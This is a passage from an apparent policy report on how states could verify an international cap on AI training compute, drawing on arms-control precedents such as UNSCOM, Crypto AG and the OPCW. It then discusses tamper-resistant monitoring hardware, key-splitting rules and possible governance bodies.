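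An accusation under an AI agreement could meet the same doubts even if it were true. If one host accused another of training a model above the cap, the other eighteen governments would have to decide whether to impose sanctions based on evidence they could not test. If the accused host were innocent, its own records would not clear its name. The accuser and the innocent host therefore both have a reason to want evidence from a system that others trust, even if each trusts its own more. But shared bodies and neutral suppliers have lost that trust before, for several reasons.

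### Inspectors accused of spying

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid much of the evidence, so UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the security services that were hiding it. The inspectors needed help from foreign intelligence agencies, and the conversations they recorded could also reveal how Saddam Hussein protected himself.

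Accounts differ over who controlled UNSCOM's eavesdropping programme. In a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, said that UN inspectors ran it. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, agreed about the early years and said that his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. But he said the United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998, with the approval of Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler. Another report republished by Global Policy Forum quotes Butler flatly denying that UNSCOM had spied for anyone or helped others to spy.

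In January 1999, the *Washington Post* reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had seen what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors helped the United States gather intelligence for use against the Iraqi government (Gellman, 1999). Annan's spokesman rejected this account of his views (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999).

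Two months later, Gellman (1999) made the more serious claim that American agencies had put agents and equipment into the inspection teams for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this from the eavesdropping that Washington had already admitted, because the newly reported operation had nothing to do with banned weapons. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM. The evidence for a hidden operation therefore comes from unnamed officials and classified documents, not from an American admission.

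The allegations were damaging even without an admission. After the January reports, Arms Control Today wrote that the allegations might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years.

France wanted a system that did not rely on officials lent by governments, according to RFE/RL. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. This made it harder for governments to place their own officers in the teams openly, but an intelligence agency can still recruit a UN employee in secret. The change also would not have addressed the hidden equipment that Gellman describes. An AI inspectorate could provide every device its inspectors use, let the host examine each one beforehand, and leave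 it in the country afterwards. *A system overview* suggests that the host could also require each team to include people of different backgrounds, who would watch one another.

Even honest inspectors may learn things that would help an enemy. War on the Rocks summarises an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the access that shows a rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. Employment rules for inspectors cannot solve this problem, so a host would have good reason to prefer automatic checks to human inspectors where possible.

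### Rigged machines from a neutral country

For decades, governments that distrusted American and Soviet equipment bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. Engineers weakened many of the machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries had bought from Crypto AG, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The BND sold its share in the 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

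The journalists had internal histories from the agencies, and few people now dispute the main facts. It is less clear who knew, though many employees apparently did not. The two companies that took over the business in 2018 denied any connection with intelligence agencies. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993.

The Crypto AG affair is also a warning about national systems. The company's customers owned the machines and ran them in their own ministries and embassies, but this did not protect them because they could not find the weakness in the design. The Soviet Union and China, which had their own strong code-making services, never became customers.

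Buying from a second supplier may not protect a state. SRF reported later in 2020 that another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, had also sold manipulated machines, so a customer that bought from both companies could have had two compromised systems.

Arms control inspectors have had little practice looking for tampering in verification equipment. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, they mainly checked that neutron detectors responded to a radioactive test source. A detector with a hidden second function could have passed this check. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors did little or no testing for changes to the detectors' software.

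A stronger test is to take some of the devices apart. Suppose the host builds ten copies of a monitoring device. The inspectors choose one at random for the data centre and four others to dismantle at home. If the host has rigged one copy, the inspectors will install it 10% of the time. Rigging two gives the host its best chance of success:

2/10 × 5/9 ≈ 11%

The first fraction is the chance that the inspectors install a rigged copy, and the second is the chance that they then leave the other rigged copy intact. Rigging more than two copies makes discovery more likely and lowers the host's chance of success. If the inspectors dismantled all nine spare copies, the host would have at most a 10% chance of success and would be caught the other 90% of the time.

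These figures hold only if dismantling a device reveals any tampering, which may not be true of chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, a saboteur at the factory can alter the traces of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control its conductivity. This adds no parts and leaves the chip's layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. States that cannot rule out such tampering need a design that still works if one of the devices is compromised.

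### When inspectors dispute their own organisation's findings

On 7 April 2018, an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed dozens of people. The Syrian government and Russia denied that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons, and Russia claimed that opponents of the government had staged the attack. OPCW inspectors did not reach the site for two weeks. In March 2019, the organisation reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The team that wrote the report had no mandate to say who was responsible.

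Leaked documents then showed disagreement among OPCW staff. An engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, concluded that someone had more probably placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Another inspector had complained in an email that an early draft of the report misrepresented the evidence. Russia and other critics accused the OPCW of suppressing the truth. After an internal inquiry, the OPCW replied in 2020 that Henderson had not belonged to the investigating team and that the other inspector had left before the team did most of its work.

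A separate OPCW team set up to identify those responsible re-examined the evidence. In January 2023, it reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. It considered and rejected the claim that someone had staged the scene. Russia and the Syrian government rejected the new report too.

Repeating the analysis therefore strengthened the finding but did not end the dispute. Governments willing to change their minds had more evidence, including an answer to the dissenting theory, but a government determined to protect an ally could still accuse the second team of bias. National evidence did not end the dispute either. France published its own assessment a week after the attack, and joined the United States and Britain in bombing Syrian sites before the inspectors had arrived, but Russia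 found French intelligence no more persuasive than the OPCW's findings.

Two teams could analyse the same records from an AI agreement without seeing each other's conclusions. The shared body would then publish both results, along with any dissent from its own staff and a reply to it. If the Douma disagreement had been published this way instead of leaked, critics would have found it harder to claim a cover-up. Publishing a dissent would still give an accused state something to quote in its defence, even if the dissent was poorly argued.

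Giving all members the raw data would let them repeat the analysis, which is a good way to address suspicions of bias, but it would also make spying easier. The Iraqi communications that could have helped other governments check UNSCOM's conclusions were also what a hostile intelligence agency wanted. Detailed recordings from AI chips have the same problem. If a joint team examined them in a secure room, as suggested earlier, a second team from other countries could independently repeat the analysis there.

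### Pressure on the people in charge

A government can influence a shared body without tampering with its equipment or evidence. In 2000, the OPCW's members unanimously reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. In 2002, the United States campaigned to remove him, accusing him of bad management and saying he had lost members' confidence. Bustani said the United States really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons ban, and OPCW inspections there would have weakened the case for war. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and some delegates feared it would stop paying if he stayed.

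In April 2002, members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. The ruling concerned his rights as an employee, so it does not settle whether Iraq was the real reason.

UNSCOM may also have faced pressure over its findings. Dixon, in the left-wing Australian weekly *Green Left*, quotes a *Washington Post* report that American officials helped shape Butler's December 1998 report on Iraqi cooperation, which came just before the air strikes. Some officials admitted trying to influence its wording, but only "at the margins". RFE/RL reported that Russia and China wanted Butler replaced, and that Russia's UN ambassador said nobody could trust him.

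An AI agreement could protect the head of a shared body by setting a single fixed term, so that the head would not need anyone's support for reappointment. A tribunal could hear the case before a dismissal rather than a year afterwards. A stricter voting rule would have helped Bustani, since abstentions did not count. The OPCW had about 145 members at the time, so requiring two-thirds of all members would have meant 97 votes to dismiss him. The same rule would make it harder to remove a director who really was incompetent or corrupt.

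The cap suggested earlier on any one member's contributions would limit financial pressure, but pressure to change draft findings needs a separate rule. The director could send the draft to every member at the same time, or to none before publication, and keep a public record of requested changes. Officials could still phone the director to ask for changes, but a successful request would be harder to hide.

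### Why a second device may not help

If twenty states rely on one monitoring device, a prover that knows its secret flaw can deceive all twenty. The flaw may do more harm than ordinary inaccuracy. *A system overview* uses a model in which a state will not cheat if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

An imperfect device can deter a state that cannot predict when the device will fail. Suppose a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if caught. A device that catches only 20% of violations is enough to deter it, because the expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain. But if the state knows exactly how to avoid detection, its expected loss falls to nearly zero.

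Two devices protect against this if their flaws are independent. If each has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a cheater can exploit, the chance that both do is 1%. However, they may use the same chip, software library or supplier. If a shared part has a 5% chance of containing such a flaw, and separate flaws bring each device's total to 10%, the chance that both are flawed is about 5.3%. With a third device that uses the same part, the chance that all three are flawed is still just over 5%.

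Separate teams can also make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program without consulting each other. When they ran each version on a million test cases, the versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Difficult parts of a problem may mislead many people, so a second team will not necessarily avoid the first team's mistakes.

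*A system overview* proposes using three small groups of computers to analyse a prover's data. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The groups use different hardware, software and suppliers. Each receives the same data and runs the same check, and the result leaves the room only if all three agree, so a single rigged group cannot send out a false result or a stolen file.

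Cankaya and colleagues designed a network device in which optical splitters let each side see exactly what the other sends and receives. The prover can recalculate the commitments that the verifier's processor produces. The prover's own equipment then passes them on at fixed times, so their timing cannot carry a hidden message. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this equipment has not altered the commitments. Each side has to trust only its own processor and the splitters.

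For the analysis, each side could use a fast but untrusted AI chip controlled by a small, simple computer. The computer would give the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so the chip could not copy that answer and would have to do the calculation to pass.

The drawback of requiring agreement is that any fault stops the process. If each of three groups failed by accident in 1% of checks, about 3% of checks would end without a result. Nobody would know at first whether the cause was a fault or sabotage. A device could also be rigged to send its owner a one-bit signal by failing. *A system overview* therefore recommends an agreed limit on faults, beyond which an investigation would begin. Engineers would need to run the system for some time before the agreement took effect to learn how often accidental faults occur.

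### How many people should hold the keys?

Some actions, such as opening the secure room or changing the approved code, need permission from several states. The parties could split a digital key among five holders and require some number of them to act together. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a curve crosses a vertical line. For a rule that needs three holders, the curve is a parabola, and each holder receives one point on it. Any three holders can combine their points to find the parabola and therefore the key, but two holders learn nothing about the key because infinitely many parabolas pass through their two points.

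If *n* people hold parts of the key and *t* of them must approve, *t* dishonest holders can open the system improperly, and *n* − *t* + 1 holders can block a proper opening by refusing to approve. Raising *t* therefore makes collusion harder but blocking easier.

The table assumes that each of five holders has a 5% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 5% chance of refusing a proper request.

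| Approvals required | Holders who can misuse the key together | Holders needed to block | Chance of possible misuse | Chance of a blocked request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Three of five looks like the best balance, but the calculation assumes that the holders decide independently. If three of them are close allies, they can open the system together. A three-of-five rule would give China little protection if the other holders were Brazil, the United States, Britain and Australia. The parties could instead require approval from both the United States and China, plus any one of the other three. Neither rival could then outvote the other, though either could keep the system closed.

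The number of approvals an action needs should depend on whether wrongly allowing it or wrongly blocking it would be worse. Releasing a model's weights can't be reversed, so it should need all five approvals, including the prover's. A routine inspection could need only three, so that a prover and one ally could not stop it. A prover might also try to avoid a bad result by refusing to unlock its files. *A system overview* counts a prover's failure to produce the data it committed to as a failed check, and the agreement could treat a withheld key the same way.

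### Designing devices together

States may find it easier to trust a device if their engineers helped design it. Britain and Norway tried joint design in a project that began in 2007. They wanted to know whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead, without learning how to build one. Britain had to keep its warhead designs secret from Norway, because sharing them would have broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

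In a 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear state and had to protect its secrets, while British experts played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium in a weapon. The teams designed an information barrier, a device that measures radiation but shows only a green or red light, using simple parts that both sides could examine.

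Joint work of this kind shows each side why the other wants a particular safeguard, and both governments gain engineers who know the device's weak points. But Britain and Norway are NATO allies, so their success is weak evidence that the United States and China could do the same. *Hardware Security at the Limit* says that after almost thirty years of work, nobody had produced a widely accepted information barrier for warhead verification. The AI devices would be more complicated, which is another reason to keep the parts that both sides must trust as simple as cable splitters.

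AI researchers have begun similar work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley, initiated by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. About 40 people from companies, universities and other organisations mostly agreed on a first version to build. The prover would declare its work, and the verifier would check it with devices added to the data centre and a separate group of computers that could send out very little information, without either side having to trust the other's chips.

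Participants also discussed what a small demonstration would need. Engineers can experiment more easily with programmable network cards, but custom-configured chips offer better security for the final device. Participants disagreed about how much a working system would change political leaders' minds. Some thought it would answer the common argument that rivals will cheat, while others thought governments currently prefer faster AI development whether or not they can verify limits.

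The largest gap was in mainland China, where Cankaya reports a small AI safety community but essentially no community working on treaty verification. If engineers in Berkeley finish the design before showing it to China, Chinese officials may trust it no more than any other foreign device.

Shih and colleagues have taken a small step towards closing this gap. Their November 2026 paper, published by the Safe AI Forum, brings together Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims, and how the two countries could pursue verification research that both trust. It groups the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Joint experiments could test each of them without requiring either government to reveal a real military project. Auditors from both countries could examine the same sample company,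 cryptographers could try to forge each other's proofs, and engineers could attack each other's network devices.

Such evidence seems to attract some interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University's security studies centre, Dong supports replicable third-party tests and records that reveal tampering, and argues that developers should not be the only ones to hold these records. This is one scholar's opinion, not Chinese policy, but it is close to what the Berkeley participants want to build.

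Joint design could also give both devices the same flaw, which using separate devices is meant to prevent. The two countries could write one specification together and then build their devices separately, with different chips and software. An error in the specification would still affect both devices, so a third team that had no part in writing it should check it for mistakes.

### Are countries without leading AI companies better inspectors?

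A Lowy Institute article from September 2026 argues that countries without leading AI companies are more trustworthy inspectors. A country with such companies might go easy on them, or use inspections to steal their rivals' secrets. Australia has no such companies to protect and no advanced AI programme that could use what it stole. It also has relevant experience. In 1996, when one state could block the test-ban treaty by refusing consensus, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. It now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

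The point about favouritism is sound, but the point about spying is weaker. A country without an advanced model might gain the most from stealing one, since it could run the stolen weights without knowing how to train them. It could also pass secrets to an ally. The Lowy Institute concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States makes it unlikely that Beijing and Washington would trust it equally. Butler was Australian and his work in Iraq involved no AI companies, but Russia and China still came to see him as too close to Washington. Switzerland had no military alliance, and its neutrality helped to sell the rigged machines.

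Australia also has growing interests in the industry. It hosts 160 data centres, and companies are developing 90 more. An agreement between its government and Anthropic commits the company to joint safety tests with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agreement could give Australian experts useful experience, but a competitor might reasonably object if the same institute judged its dispute with Anthropic.

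Choosing states without AI companies removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. The parties could deal with the rest by letting the rivals reject candidates, as the sides in some legal arbitrations do. If the United States and China could each strike five of the fifteen states without large data centres, at least five would remain. Those states could supply the third group of computers, the extra key holders and the leaders of inspection teams. They could not release a result without the other two groups of computers, so the rivals would not need to trust them nearly as much as governments once trusted Crypto AG.

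## Who could set up and run a shared system?

The most prominent political proposal for a shared body was a short "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most advanced ones). The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. The text on the Finnish president's website mentions verification once, in a request that UN members build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

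The call does not specify how an institution would "enable verification", which could mean sending inspectors into data centres or just publishing a standard form for declarations. It also leaves open the thresholds and whether the institution would check companies or governments. It treats model testing separately, saying that companies should accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The call also says governments should report serious incidents to one another and ensure that countries in every region have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", but it does not define "trusted".

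Press accounts give different numbers of signatories because some count people and others count countries. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) gives 22 leaders, while the Egyptian news site elbalad.news, in *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives 20 countries. The original list has 22 names, but two are Finnish (the president and the prime minister) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries, eight of them in the EU. Britain, France, China and the United States were not on the list, which remained open to others.

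Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and repeated its wording on verification in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing laws now and hold developers liable. That could restrain companies, but it would not help one government find out what another was doing.

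### What the United States and China have said

The United States objects to central control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He said broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that President Trump, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, called AI almost entirely positive, though in need of care, and said the United States would not let "globalist regulation" stifle it.

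This objection applies most strongly to a body that could license training runs or shut down data centres, and less to one that only gathers evidence and leaves governments to decide how to respond. But even an evidence-gathering body would need access to American data centres, and a government that wants to keep its lead may not want any limits for it to verify. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

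China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely base. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, not as a body to carry out inspections. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept inspectors from an organisation based in the other country.

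China is also wary of groups that leave it out. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised closed and exclusive "small circles" when a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. China might make the same criticism of a verification coalition. But it has not signed the Nordic call, although the call asks for the UN institution that China's stated position seems to favour.

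### What came of the US-China talks

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). They then agreed to hold another by November and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' official statements. The quoted passages both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and differ mainly in that one uses the term "super intelligence" and the other uses "AI". Neither passage mentions any checks.

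AI was again on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the summit. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention the agreement on military decisions that Bessent announced. A rule requiring human involvement would be very hard to verify anyway, because a person who approves every decision without thinking leaves the same record as one who considers each carefully.

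The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the second AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Ten days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Unless the session went far beyond its announced agenda, the two countries can use the dialogue to exchange warnings and testing practices but not to verify them. Because the dialogue is held within the trade talks, trade disputes could also disrupt it. Three days before the summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

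### Four ways to build a shared body

A **UN body** would have the widest membership. The General Assembly can create one by vote, but it cannot require a state to open its data centres to inspectors. The Security Council can impose obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them. Inspection rights would therefore need a treaty that the host states ratify.

The parties could begin with a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves detailed rules for later. This worked quickly for the ozone layer. States signed a convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting harmful chemicals in 1987, and the protocol took effect in 1989. For climate change, thirteen years passed between the convention and the first binding limits. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but the treaty that requires most of its members to accept full inspections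 took effect only in 1970.

In a 2025 paper, the researcher Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor countries' own regulation of advanced AI. A second agreement would stop states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. This would give states a strong reason to join, but it would work only if the countries that control chip supply, above all the United States, took part. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

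A **US-China arrangement that others join** would cover most of the computing power from the start. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence proposes a coalition led by the two countries, with a technical body that does much of the monitoring. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for two rivals drafting a treaty for everyone. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and states began signing the treaty less than a year later. The other countries won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, but could not enforce that promise. States that joined a US-China agreement on AI late might similarly accept inspections without having much say in how the two powers were inspected.

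A **coalition of willing states** could begin without either power. Its members could give inspectors real access to their own data centres, since nobody outside the group could veto the decision. The Paris Declaration was a small step of this kind. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that the declaration's supporters also pledged to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents.

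A **network of national bodies** would have no central authority. Bank regulators have worked this way since 1974 through the Basel Committee, where they agree on common standards that have no legal force in a country until it adopts them. The AI institutes that run joint model tests already form such a network. This option is the easiest to reconcile with the American objection, and the network would continue if one member left. But no member would have the right to enter another's data centre or see its chip register.

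| Route | Membership | Powers | Access to data centres | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN body or framework convention | Potentially every state | Standards and meetings first, inspections only by later treaty | None until hosts consent | Years, possibly more than a decade |
| US-China arrangement that others join | The two powers, then others | Could be strong, if both agree | The most important sites, though other members may get only summaries | Months to agree if both leaders want it, longer to build |
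| Coalition of willing states | Whoever accepts the rules | Strong over members, indirect over outsiders | Members' own sites | Months for shared offices, perhaps a few years for inspections |
| Network of national bodies | National regulators and institutes | Advice, common methods and peer pressure | Only what each national law gives its own regulator | Already working for some model tests |

These speeds are judgements based on past agreements. A combination seems more likely than any one of the options alone. A network could write the methods, a coalition could try them out, and a US-China agreement could adopt whatever worked. The UN could provide scientific advice throughout. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on the day of the Nordic call.

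### What could a coalition verify without the two powers?

The 20 countries behind the Nordic call have not agreed to any limits, but suppose they adopted the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and a joint inspectorate.

The inspectorate could check its members' data centres as thoroughly as those members allowed. This would cover only a small part of the world's computing power. In a 2025 dataset of known AI supercomputers, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China. If those shares applied to all the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, only about 2 million would be outside those two countries, and some of these would be in countries outside the coalition, such as Britain, France and Japan.

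Even 2 million chips are a lot to check, because at the speed assumed earlier they could complete about 200 training runs at the cap every month. American companies also use some of these chips. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the call, is to host a campus for OpenAI with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. That is enough to power roughly a million H100s, which could reach the cap in about seven hours. A coalition that included the Emirates could therefore inspect some of American companies' work abroad, unless the US government made secrecy a condition of supplying the chips.

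A coalition could reach developers elsewhere through the **models they sell in its markets**. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission if it puts the model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. A coalition could go further and require cryptographic commitments from the training run, followed by a check in a neutral data centre.

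A developer might sell an older model in the coalition's markets and keep its best one for customers elsewhere or for its own use. The rule would also miss models built for a foreign army. And the coalition might want access to American models more than American companies want its customers. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that in June 2026 leaders of seven large economies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. The US government could leave countries out of the scheme if it disliked their demands.

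**Imported chips** are easier to track because they cross a border. Each member could require importers to enter every advanced chip in a shared register before customs released it. The coalition would need its own records even where the United States already controls exports. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule that requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule exempts companies based in the United States, so a register built from American licences would miss their chips. Of the five countries, only Singapore has signed the call, so a coalition would also have to watch for chips arriving through neighbouring countries.

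The coalition has one unusual advantage because the Netherlands, the home of ASML, signed the call. The coalition could in principle ask chip factories to report the identifiers of all new chips in return for new ASML machines and repairs. This would be a very aggressive step, and the United States could retaliate by restricting the American parts that the machines contain. The factories also could not easily report where their customers took the chips.

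Without the United States and China, the coalition could not count the chips in their data centres or find out what those chips were calculating. Satellite images would show roughly how many large sites each country had, and public leaks and whistleblowers might sometimes reveal more. But the coalition could not rule out a secret run in either country, or find the other half of a split run by comparing a member's register with an American or Chinese one. If a company on its territory explained some hours by pointing to records in the United States that inspectors could not see, the coalition could at least refuse to count those hours.

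A cap that applied only to coalition members would therefore do little to limit the leading developers, and might encourage companies to move their training abroad. The coalition would be more useful for proving that the inspections work. It could also apply rules that members want regardless of what others do, such as a ban on unregistered data centres.

### What could start before a treaty?

Countries can start setting up a verification system before its treaty takes effect, as they did with the nuclear test-ban network. The treaty's signatories set up a preparatory organisation in November 1996, two months after the first signatures. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but it helps to pay for the network and hosts some of its stations. A government can therefore take part in verification without accepting the treaty's limit, which may be the only way to involve the United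 States and China in AI verification at first.

A shared system could start with a channel for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on when to notify each other, for instance when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country. They would also need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

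A channel only carries what the sender chooses to report. The sender could attach a cryptographic commitment to the relevant computer records, so that an alert could be checked later if the two sides agreed to an investigation. This would also work for a larger group.

Several other steps would need only national decisions. Legislators could require owners of large data centres to declare their chips in a common format, and customs offices could start the import register. The shared office for satellite images and the trials in volunteer data centres suggested earlier would not need a treaty either.

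Chinese engineers could join those trials. Australia, which signed the Nordic call, agreed in November 2026 to hold an AI dialogue with China on safety, governance and applications, the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported in *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Officials could use the dialogue to invite Chinese experts to a test in an Australian data centre. However, Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing allow. Early work will probably make the most progress on tools that either country can examine without depending on the other.

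### Who gets in, who votes and who can leave?

Founding members would decide most of this in the text of the agreement, and their choices would be hard to reverse. It would be a mistake to require every state on a long list to join before anything takes effect. The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The twenty-state agreement could instead take effect once three of the five hosts and ten other states had ratified it, and members could be allowed to leave if the remaining hosts had not joined within a few years.

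Later applicants could join by meeting fixed conditions, such as declaring their chips and admitting inspectors. Existing members would vote only on whether an applicant had met those conditions, so that one rival could not keep another out. If the United States or China stayed away at first, a reserved seat on the governing council would make it easier for that country to join later. Until then, it could send non-voting observers.

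If decisions needed a simple majority of the twenty states, or eleven votes, the fifteen states without large data centres could outvote all five hosts. The hosts would probably not accept this. The agreement could instead require a majority in each group, which means at least three hosts and eight of the others. This would protect the hosts, but it would also let any three of them block a decision.

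For inspections, what happens when members disagree matters more. If a challenge visit needs approval from three-quarters of members, or 15 of 20 votes, six states could block it by refusing. If the visit instead goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it, as under the chemical weapons ban, an accused state would need 14 allies to block it. The second rule is much safer for verification. The agreement could deter frivolous accusations with the yearly quota suggested earlier.

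The agreement could set the rules for sharing findings in advance. Members should not vote on who sees a particular finding, because a majority could suppress a report about an ally. All members would receive each finding and its supporting evidence on the same day, except for details such as exact addresses and trade secrets, which authorised specialists could examine in a secure room. The body would publish a summary after a set period. It could also offer findings to non-members in exchange for their data, if the state concerned agreed.

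Governments will probably insist on a right to leave a shared system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave with three months' notice. In 1993, North Korea gave notice, then suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. It had already expelled the inspectors, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

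An AI agreement could prevent that trick by restarting the full notice period each time, and could require inspections to continue until the last day. But once a host had left, its 20,000 chips could reach the cap in about two weeks, so the other members would have to prepare their response during the notice period, and six months would give them more time than three. If the departing state kept some of its chips in a neutral data centre, the others could refuse to release them until it had answered outstanding questions.

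Expelling a state that breaks the rules would usually be a mistake, because it would end the inspections when they were most needed. Members could instead suspend the state's vote and its access to other countries' findings, while still requiring it to admit inspectors.
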